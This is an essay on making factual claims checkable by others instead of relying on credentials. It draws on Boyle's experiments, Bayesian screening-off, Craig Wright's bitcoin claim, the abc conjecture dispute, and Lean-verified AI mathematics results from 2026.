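# Making evidence checkable by others instead of asking for trust in credentials

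## Believing the speaker and checking the evidence

Someone who makes a factual claim can ask others to believe it because of who they are, such as a doctor, an eyewitness or a laboratory with a good reputation. They can also share the evidence, so that others can test the claim without having to judge the person who made it. Most claims come with some of each. A surveyor's report, for example, lists the surveyor's qualifications and includes photographs of the damp. A company that reports how its AI system behaved in an internal test may publish the whole test, a summary or only the result.

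Natural philosophers argued in the 1660s about how far checking the evidence can replace believing the speaker, and more recent writers have framed the question in terms of probability. Evidence that others can check removes most of the need to trust a claimant's reasoning but much less of the need to trust the claimant's honesty, and the two kinds of trust are easy to confuse.

### A cold bedroom

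Suppose a tenant tells her landlord that her bedroom falls below 15 °C on winter nights with the radiator on full. She is the claimant, the person or body that makes a claim and holds the evidence for it. The landlord wants to know whether she is right before he pays for a new radiator. He is the checker, meaning anyone other than the claimant who tests the claim against evidence. If she tells him only that the room is freezing, she offers testimony, which is her word alone. If she adds that she is a heating engineer, she also offers a credential, which is a fact about the claimant (a degree, a post, a reputation, a record of past claims) that the claimant offers, or the checker takes, as a reason to believe the claim.

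Now suppose she leaves a temperature logger on the bedside table for three weeks, taking a reading every ten minutes, and sends the landlord the file. Those readings, about three thousand of them, are the raw record, meaning the earliest stored form of an observation, before anyone has selected from it, cleaned it or summarised it. An email giving the average overnight temperature is not a raw record, even if the average is correct.

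The landlord can open the file and calculate the overnight temperatures himself. This is re-analysis, which means repeating the calculation on the claimant's own data, and it would show whether the tenant had got her sums wrong or had counted the mornings when she airs the room. Or he can put his own logger in the bedroom for a week. This is replication, which means collecting new data to test the same claim. People often confuse the two, but replication does not strictly test the tenant's file. If the landlord's week is mild and the room stays at 17 °C, her readings from three colder weeks may still be accurate.

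Re-analysis does not check how the numbers got into the file. The tenant might have stood the logger outside on the windowsill, and the landlord's arithmetic would still work. A record's provenance is its history, including where it came from and what anyone has done to it since. Much of the difficulty in making evidence checkable lies in establishing provenance.

### Boyle and his readers

The ambition to do without testimony has an official motto. The Royal Society, the scientific academy that began meeting in London in 1660, adopted *Nullius in verba* in its First Charter of 1662. It takes the phrase to mean "take nobody's word for it", and describes it as the Fellows' determination to verify statements by experiment. (The popular rendering "nothing in words" is a mistranslation, as Greg Dawes complains, and a stubborn one.)

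Nobody can follow this rule literally. In *Nullius in verba*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) points out that an early Fellow could bring a new telescope or prism to a meeting and demonstrate it, whereas modern results come from equipment that few people will ever see. He still finds some things anyone can check. Different constellations are visible at different latitudes, which helped the ancient Greeks work out the shape of the Earth. In Iceland, a guide had to walk Paulson's party fifteen minutes past the observation point for a glacier because the ice had retreated. His fifty-year-old book on roses gives a pruning date that is now off by a month. These are real checks, but each tests only a small part of a large claim. A shrunken glacier is good evidence of warming but doesn't reveal much about the cause, and Paulson notes that some people now accept the warming but still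 reject the cause.

In 1660 Robert Boyle, an early Fellow of the Royal Society, published forty-three experiments with an air-pump, a hand-worked machine that drew the air out of a glass globe of about thirty quarts. Almost none of his readers could repeat them. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, could find only six or seven such machines in the decade after the invention, two or three of them Boyle's own.

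Boyle's solution was to multiply witnesses. According to Shapin and Schaffer's *Seeing and Believing* (1985), he performed trials in front of an audience, and the Society planned a register for those present to sign. He also published his procedures in enough detail for others to repeat them, but few people did. Some years later, he had heard of only one or two other working engines, and by the mid-1670s he suspected that nobody would ever re-examine many of the experiments. So he had to rely mostly on his written reports to convince people. He gave enough detail for readers to picture the scene and feel no need to have been in the room, which Shapin and Schaffer call "virtual witnessing". He apologised for being long-winded but still included details such as the paste of quicklime and cheese scrapings he used to mend cracked glass.

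Boyle also reported failures. In his thirty-first experiment, he took two polished marble discs, which cling together in open air, and predicted that they would separate once the pump had removed the air around them. He wetted the faces with alcohol to improve the fit, hung a four-ounce weight from the lower disc and began pumping. The discs stayed together. Boyle printed this result and blamed leakage, because he thought enough air remained in the globe to hold the discs together. Readers may find that explanation a little convenient, but they can question it only because Boyle published the failure. He had also promised to leave "a conspicuous interval" between his account of what happened and his thoughts about it, so that people could read one without the other.

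Credentials still mattered, though. Boyle named the Oxford professors who had watched his most important experiments, and Shapin and Schaffer observe that an Oxford professor's word counted for more than an Oxfordshire peasant's. Boyle's modest manner impressed people partly because they knew he was the son of an earl. Shapin later wrote a book on the theme, *A Social History of Truth*, which an editor's note to Wintroub's *The pharmakon of ‘If’* credits with establishing that gentlemanly honour and trust were the basis of certainty in the period.

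A report in Boyle's style falls between testimony and evidence. Its detail makes lying harder and gives opponents more chances to catch a lie, but a reader who has pictured an experiment has not tested anything. Shapin and Schaffer rank replication above this kind of virtual witnessing because it eliminates reliance on testimony altogether. That is true only for the person who replicates the experiment, since everyone else still relies on testimony, now from two people instead of one.

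### Screening off

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) uses probability to explain why evidence should make the speaker matter less. In his first scene, a listener named Arthur hears a surprising assertion about rocks from a famous geologist and judges it 90% probable. Arthur then hears an equally surprising assertion from a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and judges it 10% probable. In a second scene, one speaker gives Arthur a detailed case for a claim about physics, with references, and another gives a feeble case for a different claim. Arthur again judges the first claim 90% probable and the second 10%.

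A strong speaker and a strong argument look interchangeable until Arthur asks for the missing information. The geologist and the delinquent then give equally good, full technical cases with references that check out, and the two physics speakers turn out to have the same credentials. The geologist's lead over the delinquent nearly disappears, while the better physics argument keeps its lead over the worse one. People who know a speaker's standing still want to hear the argument, but the standing adds little once they fully know the argument.

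Yudkowsky explains this with the example of a sprinkler. It runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night shouldn't change that estimate. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so the time of day is irrelevant once we know whether the sprinkler is running. In general, A screens off B from a claim when B no longer changes the claim's probability once we know A.

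For argument and authority he draws the same kind of chain:

Truth → Argument goodness → Expert belief

If something is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments tend to come round to it. A listener who learns only that an expert believes the claim reasons backwards along the arrows, from the belief to some unseen body of argument and from there to the truth. A listener who can inspect the argument directly is already standing at the middle of the chain, and what lies further down it adds nothing:

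P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The same reasoning does not show that authority screens off argument, because the arguments cause the expert's belief, and that belief only roughly reflects their strength. A listener who learns that a geologist is convinced still doesn't know whether her case is decisive or middling, so seeing the case can change the listener's confidence considerably.

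### The same claim from two tenants

Suppose one in ten complaints about a cold bedroom turns out to be justified. A landlord who receives such a complaint starts with a 10% probability that it is justified, or odds of 1 to 9. To update the odds, he multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

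Suppose a heating engineer's word alone has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the word of a tenant the landlord knows nothing about has a ratio of 1.5. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the engineer's word raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and the tenant's raises them to 1.5 to 9, or 14%. With only testimony to go on, the landlord is right to let the credential more than double the probability.

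Then each tenant sends a logger file and the landlord checks it. Suppose a file passes his check 95% of the time if the claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false (because of a faulty logger, say). A pass then multiplies the original odds of 1 to 9 by 95/2, or 47.5. The new odds are 47.5 to 9, a probability of 84% for both the engineer and the stranger.

It would count the same thing twice to start from 31% and 14% and multiply those odds by 47.5, which would give 95% for the engineer and 89% for the stranger. The engineer's word was informative because engineers are more likely to make such a complaint when they have something like the file to support it. Once the landlord has the file, he learns nothing more from that inference.

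The figures do fit together. Write *a* for the chance that the engineer makes the claim when evidence good enough to pass exists, and *b* for the chance that she makes it when no such evidence exists. Her bare word then has the ratio

(0.95*a* + 0.05*b*) / (0.02*a* + 0.98*b*)

and this equals 4 when *a* is about 4.4 times *b*. An engineer of that sort deserves real weight when she has only her word to offer, and no extra weight once the landlord has the evidence. The same goes for failure. If the file fails the check, the probability drops to about 0.6%, and her being an engineer does not rescue it.

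### Where trust comes back

All of this assumes that the evidence came from the bedroom. Yudkowsky's chain has no arrow for a claimant who makes up the evidence.

Suppose there is a further 10% chance that a false claim comes with fabricated evidence good enough to pass the landlord's check. False claims now pass 12% of the time instead of 2%. The likelihood ratio falls from 47.5 to about 7.9, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 84% to 47%. The file, the check and the result are the same as before, but the landlord should now think the claim slightly more likely false than true.

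| Further chance that a false claim comes with fabricated evidence | Probability of the claim once the evidence has passed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 25% |

A stricter check of the same kind hardly helps. If the landlord cut honest errors from 2% to zero but left fabrications at 10%, his confidence would rise only from 47% to 51%. If he instead cut fabrications to 1% and left honest errors at 2%, it would rise to 78%. So examining a file more closely is mostly wasted effort if the real doubt is about where it came from.

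The credential matters again because the file could be forged. If the landlord thinks that an engineer with a licence to lose would forge a file 1% of the time when her claim was false, and that a stranger would do so 10% of the time, he should put the probability that the claim is true at 78% for the engineer and 47% for the stranger. This gap is wider than when he had only their word, though other numbers could make it narrower. The credential also matters for a different reason. Before, the landlord cared whether the engineer knew about heating. Now he cares whether she is honest and what she stands to lose, and a degree in thermodynamics is little evidence of either. If anything, an engineer knows better than most people what a plausible temperature file looks like, which would help her forge one.

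Yudkowsky has an example elsewhere in the essay that explains why this happens, though he uses it for another purpose. Roll two dice. The first die carries no information about the second. But if somebody announces that they add up to seven, then seeing a six on the first reveals a one on the second. Two unrelated causes become informative about each other once their joint effect is known. A file that passes has two possible causes as well:

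Truth → Evidence that passes ← Fabrication

The tenant's honesty may have no bearing on the temperature of the bedroom until a file arrives that passes the check. After that, the less likely it is that she forged the file, the more likely it is that the room was cold.

This is why the difference between re-analysis and replication matters. A landlord who reworks the tenant's figures no longer depends on her reasoning, but he depends on her data as much as before. To remove that dependence too, he needs an observation that she did not supply. A week with his own logger, if it has the same error rates as before and nobody interferes with it, would raise his confidence from 10% to 84%, regardless of who the tenant was or what he thought of her. An easier but weaker check is to compare her readings with a weather station's records, which she does not control. If the bedroom really was that cold,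 it should have been coldest on roughly the same nights as the town. A forger could make her figures fit the weather records, but only if she thought to consult them.

What the landlord sees on his own logger settles the question for him, but if the dispute goes to a tribunal, the panel has to decide whether to believe him. Boyle drew a comparison with murder trials, where one witness was not enough to convict but two of equal credit ordinarily were, because their separate probabilities concur. Suppose a claim starts at 10% probability, and each witness is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. One witness raises the probability to 31%, two to 64% and three to 88%, provided that each observed the thing separately. Three engineers who have all read the tenant's file are good protection against a slip in her arithmetic. But if the readings in the file came from a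 logger on the windowsill, the second and third engineers add nothing, because they rely on the same misleading readings as the first.

### Limits on the argument's side

Even with honest data, the equation holds only under certain conditions, some of which Yudkowsky states. The first is that Arthur understands what he hears. Technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to a listener who cannot follow them, and his belief in them depends on who makes them.

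The cost of a poor checker can be put in the same terms as before. Imagine a landlord who half understands logger files, so that true claims still pass his check 95% of the time but false ones pass 40% of the time. His check has a ratio of about 2.4. When a stranger's file passes it, he should be at 21%, which is lower than the 31% he would have reached by taking a heating engineer's word and looking at nothing. And he may not realise it, since people are often bad at telling whether they know enough to follow a specialist argument. The best reply is that the checker need not be the person who wants to know. If the tenant releases the file, the landlord can show it to an engineer of his own choosing. He still has to trust somebody, but it is no longer somebody with a radiator to gain. (What a person should do who can neither check nor find a checker is a further problem.)

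Understanding the evidence also does not help a checker who will not accept the result. Paulson mentions flat-earthers who run experiments, detect the Earth's curvature or rotation, and reject the conclusion anyway. Likelihood ratios describe how much evidence should change a belief, but giving people the raw record cannot make them update their beliefs accordingly.

Yudkowsky also concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and that a listener cannot make up for a lesser authority's ignorance by listening carefully to what that authority did consider. If one make of logger read two degrees low as its battery ran down, a heating engineer might know this and allow for it. A tenant with no training could send a complete and honest file with a sound calculation and still be wrong by two degrees, without either side noticing. Deliberately leaving out the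 mild nights is a different fault from this kind of ignorance and has different remedies.

In *The Anti-Hansonian Heuristic* (Econlib, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan offers a partial solution for arguing with a friend who has read more than he has. He grants that the friend has read more, then asks what he himself would conclude if he had seen the same evidence. Nine times out of ten, he says, the friend admits that Caplan would still disagree, so the unseen evidence isn't the reason they differ. One time in ten, the friend insists that the evidence would change Caplan's mind, and if Caplan trusts the friend, he should change it immediately. He can occasionally check the friend's prediction by asking for the evidence and seeing whether he reacts as predicted.

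The nine-in-ten figure is Caplan's impression, and he offers no count. The question also depends on the friend being candid and able to imagine a different reader, which is a lot to ask. The audit seems like the valuable part, because a person who expects to have to produce the evidence one time in ten has a reason to be careful the other nine times. A small amount of checking can therefore support a large amount of trust. Caplan aims the method at experts whose conclusions he already doubts, but the landlord could also ask a friendly engineer whether anything about these loggers would change his mind.

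Robin Hanson, the economist in Caplan's title, raised the most damaging objection to Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that only a few technical fields have full technical cases, with references, presented to an audience that can follow all of them, and that even there people seldom bother to make them. When someone does seem to be making such a case, the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

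The middle box in Yudkowsky's diagram, "argument goodness", stands for two things: the considerations that moved the expert and the argument the expert then gave to Arthur. Only the considerations would screen off the expert's belief completely, and Arthur has only the argument. *Against Modesty's Bailey*, a later essay in the same spirit as Yudkowsky's, has the same gap. It argues that an informed person's belief can stop being evidence for a claim once one has thought enough about the claim and about why that person holds it. That is right, but people have trouble conveying why they believe something.

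Yudkowsky partly grants this. He accepts that the strength of a step in an argument may depend on intuitions that a listener could not duplicate without the same thirty years of experience. He also accepts that if he and E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent decades on probability theory, made the identical statement about probability, Jaynes would deserve slightly more belief. But he argues that this advantage is small, that it holds only when all else is equal, and that a better argument overturns it. He has found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, and on that point he trusts the algebra over Jaynes.

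Whether the advantage is small must depend on the field. In the landlord's case, if the engineer's word kept a ratio of 1.5 even after her file had passed, the 84% would rise to 89%, which would hardly change what he does about the radiator. Where the written argument is thin and most of the judgement comes from practice, as with a doctor who thinks that a patient looks wrong, the weight left in the expert's word could easily exceed that of the argument. Hanson's critics can also reply that people's usual mistake is to defer too much when they could have assessed at least part of the argument, and that experts follow the herd as well. They may be right, but it is hard to know which way people err on the whole, and the reply plainly fails for some subjects. The observations that bear on the causes of global warming are so numerous that an amateur who tried to weigh them all alone would probably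 do worse than one who put the effort into choosing whom to believe.

When experts cannot explain their reasons, others can still check their expertise by testing their verdicts. This seems worth the trouble, because the claim that an expert's bare word is good evidence is itself a factual one, and shakier than most people suppose. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites empirical evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. If that held for heating engineers, their word would have a ratio of about 1 and the landlord should have stayed at 10%. It surely does not hold for everything an engineer says, but the landlord cannot tell from the job title which things it does hold for.

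Suppose the engineer can hear from the hallway that a boiler's pump is failing but cannot explain how. The landlord writes down her verdict on forty boilers, then has a mechanic open them all. She had correctly said that sixteen of the twenty bad pumps were failing, but had said the same of four of the twenty sound ones. Her verdict that a pump is failing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same figure the landlord first gave her for being an engineer. Forty boilers is a small sample, and the ratio applies only to pumps.

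## Which claims can be checked, and by whom

The test of the engineer's ear worked because the landlord had access to the boilers, a mechanic could open them, and every pump turned out to be either sound or failing. Many claims are much harder to check. Six conditions determine whether an outsider can feasibly check a claim and learn something from the result.

1. The checker has access to the evidence. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Outsiders can read about a million lines of computer code that encode the proof. But OpenAI had yet to share the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.
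2. The checker has the competence to follow it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at ten specialised research problems, concedes that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".
3. Checking costs much less than producing the result. A landlord who had to rebuild the heating system to find out whether his tenant was right would not bother.
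4. The checker examines the same object that the claim is about. An OpenAI manager once announced that the model GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which a website listed as open. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports, the site's owner replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because the false part of the claim was that they were new.
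5. The event can happen again, or it left a lasting trace. Last January's cold nights will not come back, but the tenant's logger file remains. An unrecorded conversation offers neither.
6. Both sides agree beforehand what counts as passing. Otherwise the claimant can call any result a success, and the doubter can always ask for one more test. The tenant and the landlord should settle on 15 °C, and on what counts as night, before anyone opens the file.

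Someone who lacks what they need to check a claim can sometimes get it from others, as a landlord does when he hires an engineer for his expertise. But nobody can check a claim if the trace they would need to examine never existed.

### Slow to find, quick to check

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8,051. If she tries dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), she fails 22 times before she reaches 83, which divides 8,051 to give 97. Someone who is told the answer can check it with one multiplication, by confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

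The gap between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. A laptop can multiply two primes to get a six-hundred-digit number in a fraction of a second, but if the primes are secret, no publicly known method would find them in a practical time on today's computers. The gap depends on the methods people know, though, and nobody has proved that factorising must be slow. Even 8,051 has a shortcut, because it is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

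A checker also does not need to know who supplied a number's factors or how. Any two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 are factors of it, so nobody can forge them the way a tenant can forge a temperature file.

| Claim | What the checker does | Who can do it | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation: these two numbers multiply to 8,051 | Multiplies them | Anyone | Nothing about the claimant |
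| Digital signature: the holder of this key signed this message | Runs a short calculation | Anyone with the public key | That the key belongs to the person named |
| Formal proof: this theorem follows from the axioms | Runs a proof checker and reads the statement | Anyone with a large enough computer, plus a specialist reader | The checking software and the reader |
| Clinical trial: this drug lowers blood pressure | Re-analyses the patient data or runs a new trial | Statisticians with access, or a team with money and patients | In a re-analysis, how the first team collected the data |
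| Single past event: she promised this at a meeting | Compares recordings, messages and witnesses | Whoever can obtain them | That the traces are genuine and complete |
| Practised intuition: he can hear a failing pump | Scores past verdicts against what happened | Whoever can learn the outcomes | That the next case resembles the old ones |

The order is rough, since a good recording can make a past event easier to check than a drug trial. Most claims about how an AI system behaves belong in the lower half, and their exact position depends on whether outsiders can rerun the test.

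### The signature Craig Wright did not produce

Digital signatures put the cost gap to practical use. A signer makes a pair of keys, one private and one public, and publishes only the public one. A toy version can use 8,051. The signer publishes that number together with the exponent 5. Because she knows the factors, she can work out a private exponent that undoes the public one, here 3,149. (The product 82 × 96 is 7,872, and 5 × 3,149 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by it.)

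A checker now asks her to sign the number 705. She raises 705 to the power 3,149, divides by 8,051 and keeps the remainder, which is 7. To check the signature, he raises 7 to the power 5, which gives 16,807, and divides by 8,051. The remainder is 705, so the signature passes. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to sign a message of the checker's choosing without the private key.

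Satoshi Nakamoto is the pseudonym of whoever designed the digital currency bitcoin and launched it in 2009. Making a bitcoin signature requires a private key, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Some of Satoshi's public keys are on bitcoin's public ledger, so someone who claims to be Satoshi could support the claim by signing a new message with a matching private key. Strangers anywhere could check the signature within minutes.

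Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, publicly claimed to be Satoshi in 2016 and published what looked like a new signature made with Satoshi's key. Readers soon traced it to a bitcoin transaction from 2009. The signature was real, but anybody could have copied it from the ledger. Wright also gave private demonstrations. One persuaded Gavin Andresen, a leading bitcoin developer, who later accepted that Wright might have fooled him.

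A missing signature counts against a claimant but doesn't prove that the claimant is lying, because the real Satoshi could have lost the keys. A signature isn't conclusive either, since a thief could sign with stolen keys. Suppose the real Satoshi, in Wright's position, would have had an 80% chance of being able and willing to sign, and an impostor without the keys could never sign. The absence of a signature then divides the odds that Wright is Satoshi by five.

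The Crypto Open Patent Alliance, an industry body, asked the High Court in London to decide whether Wright was Satoshi, and the court had to rely on documents and witnesses. In *COPA v Wright* (2024), after a trial of more than five weeks, Mr Justice Mellor declared that Wright was not Satoshi and found that he had forged documents on a grand scale. If Wright had held Satoshi's private keys, he could have signed a message of the court's choosing with almost no effort.

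### An anonymous proof and a professor's proof

In 2011 somebody on the message board 4chan asked how to watch a fourteen-episode anime series in every possible order with as few viewings as possible. The orders may overlap. For three episodes, the sequence 123121321 contains all six orders in nine viewings. Mathematicians call such a sequence a superpermutation. An anonymous user replied with a proof that for *n* episodes the sequence must have at least

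*n*! + (*n* − 1)! + (*n* − 2)! + *n* − 3

viewings, where *n*! is the number of orders in which *n* things can come. For fourteen episodes, that is 93,884,313,611.

The case of three episodes illustrates the argument. The first order takes three viewings, and each of the other five takes at least one more, so at least eight are needed. A single extra viewing produces a new order only if it repeats the first of the last three episodes watched. So 123 leads to 231, then to 312, then back to 123. Reaching the other three orders takes at least one further viewing, which raises the minimum to nine.

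Mathematicians paid the post little attention until 2018, when Robin Houston, Jay Pantone and Vince Vatter confirmed the argument and wrote it up in standard form, with "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as first author. They could check the proof without knowing the poster's credentials. But specialists had largely overlooked a correct and fairly short public proof for seven years, probably because neither its author nor its venue gave them a reason to read it.

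In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a professor at Kyoto University, claimed a proof of the abc conjecture, and he had no trouble finding readers for it. The conjecture concerns whole numbers *a* + *b* = *c* that share no common factor. It compares *c* with *d*, the product of the distinct primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6 and *c* is larger than *d*. The conjecture is that *c* rarely exceeds *d* by much. More precisely, for any ε above zero, only finitely many triples have *c* > *d*^(1+ε).

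Mochizuki's proof depends on a vast theory of his own, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Three months after he posted it, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) that it was his responsibility to convince others, not theirs to try to understand him. Specialists did try for years. An essay in Inference (2019) notes that number theorists could tell at once that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was groundbreaking, though flawed. They could not agree on whether Mochizuki's papers were groundbreaking.

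In 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, objected to the derivation of Corollary 3.12 in Mochizuki's proof. Mochizuki rejected the objection. In April 2020 his colleagues announced that the proof would appear in a journal of which he was chief editor, but the blog post *Latest on abc* quotes Scholze saying that his judgement had not changed. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Kirti Joshi (2025) finds a gap in a theorem on which Mochizuki builds, but presents IUT as a special case of a theory of his own. Most of the field still considers the conjecture open and IUT flawed, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, and hardly any expert will discuss it with journalists.

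Anyone can download Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture, but few people can understand them, and learning to takes years. Checking his proof is therefore not much less work than producing it was. Good mathematicians put in the time because of his reputation, but most of them were not convinced that the proof was right.

In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) reports on the first steps towards writing his theory in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. The April report is preliminary, and its code for the disputed step is only a skeleton, so outsiders do not yet have a complete proof to run.

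### What a proof checker verifies

Thomas Hales, in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and could say only that they were 99% certain. Hales then organised a computer check, which took from 2003 to 2014.

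In Lean, the author writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as computer code, usually using Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts have vetted. A large part of the program, the elaborator, translates this code into a minimal logical language. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks that each step of the translation follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from axioms, which are assumptions taken without proof. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

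An author can still cheat by adding convenient axioms, or leave a gap by writing "sorry" where a proof should be. Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, including the one that "sorry" introduces. A complete proof normally needs at most three standard axioms. Jason Rute (2025), writing on a forum for Lean users, thinks each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Lean's reference manual separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that exploit the software, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For those it recommends a tool called comparator. The person checking the proof writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the claimant's code in an isolated environment and exports the finished proof as inert data. Lean's kernel, an independent checking program or both then check this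 data, and comparator confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the checker's file. The tool's documented settings name the theorem and the permitted axioms, so both sides can know in advance what counts as passing.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* on his blog, Xena, on 12 November 2026. The post lists four questions to ask about any proof said to be checked in Lean. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does the code prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

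Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and he published it as 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities answered Buzzard's questions in the proof's favour in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two tools had matched the theorem to Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. In theory, a bug could still have let a false proof through, but only if every checker shared it.

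Alpöge had worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *Uma IA resolve a hipótese de Riemann* (2026). One of the independent checkers needed 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, Xataka reports. Checking took far less time, though the 28 minutes does not include compiling the code. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

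### What the human reader still has to do

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the headline. Buzzard gives the example of a line of Lean code which states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

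A slip is more dangerous when it leaves the statement true but different from the one intended, because the proof can then pass. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) describes a test of Aristotle, an automated prover, on 823 problems from a classic collection in analysis. Aristotle produced complete, compiler-verified proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal versions correctly expressed the original problem. The study is self-published and covers one system, so the rate of mismatches may not carry over, but even a much lower rate would matter to a reader who hears only that the proofs passed.

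How much someone has to read varies enormously. Stating the Riemann Hypothesis takes one line on top of definitions that experts had already vetted, and Alpöge did not write that line. By contrast, the statement in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked all the crucial ones. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

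Mochizuki would face the same difficulty if he finished formalising the disputed step. Scholze and Stix think they can simplify away features of the theory that he considers essential, so each side could write its own definitions and reject the other's. A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture itself would be harder to dispute. The conjecture is short to state, both sides agree on what it means, and a proof from the standard axioms would be valid whatever anyone thought of the theory behind it.

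A proof can also pass every check and still be hard to understand. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein is writing a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, and Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that his draft still leaves a central part of the reasoning to the code. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, applies a different standard, requiring publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

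### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. For an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and taken responsibility for their correctness. This time many results came without formal proofs. By late November about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

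The rest need human referees. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and that it revised fourteen more. None of the three had a Lean proof. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it. Even willing readers cannot follow some of the writing. A senior mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried reading the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

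Lean code gives a reader much more evidence, but only after somebody has read the statement it proves. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, only that it accompanied the papers.

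Independent mathematicians have confirmed much less of the collection than one might expect from the amount of code. The outside advisory group that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In mid-November Buzzard wrote on Xena that nobody had yet systematically applied his four questions to the collection, though he had no reason to expect failures. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also ran checks on the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without Lean verification. These forecasts carry some weight because they come from people who know the field, but they don't replace checking the proofs.

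The Yang–Mills result, which OpenAI announced separately, gives an idea of the work involved. Five external physicists convened by the company took until 10 November, about two weeks after the announcement, to declare that the formal statement matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the long written proof. Most of the 372 groups of results probably have simpler statements, but each needs a reader who knows the subject well enough to notice if the code proves something else.

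## Preparing the raw record for release

A formal proof contains everything a checker needs except an understanding of the statement. The evidence for a claim about a bedroom or a drug, however, starts out scattered across instruments, notebooks and people's memories. Somebody has to assemble it before a stranger can use it, and usually only the claimant can.

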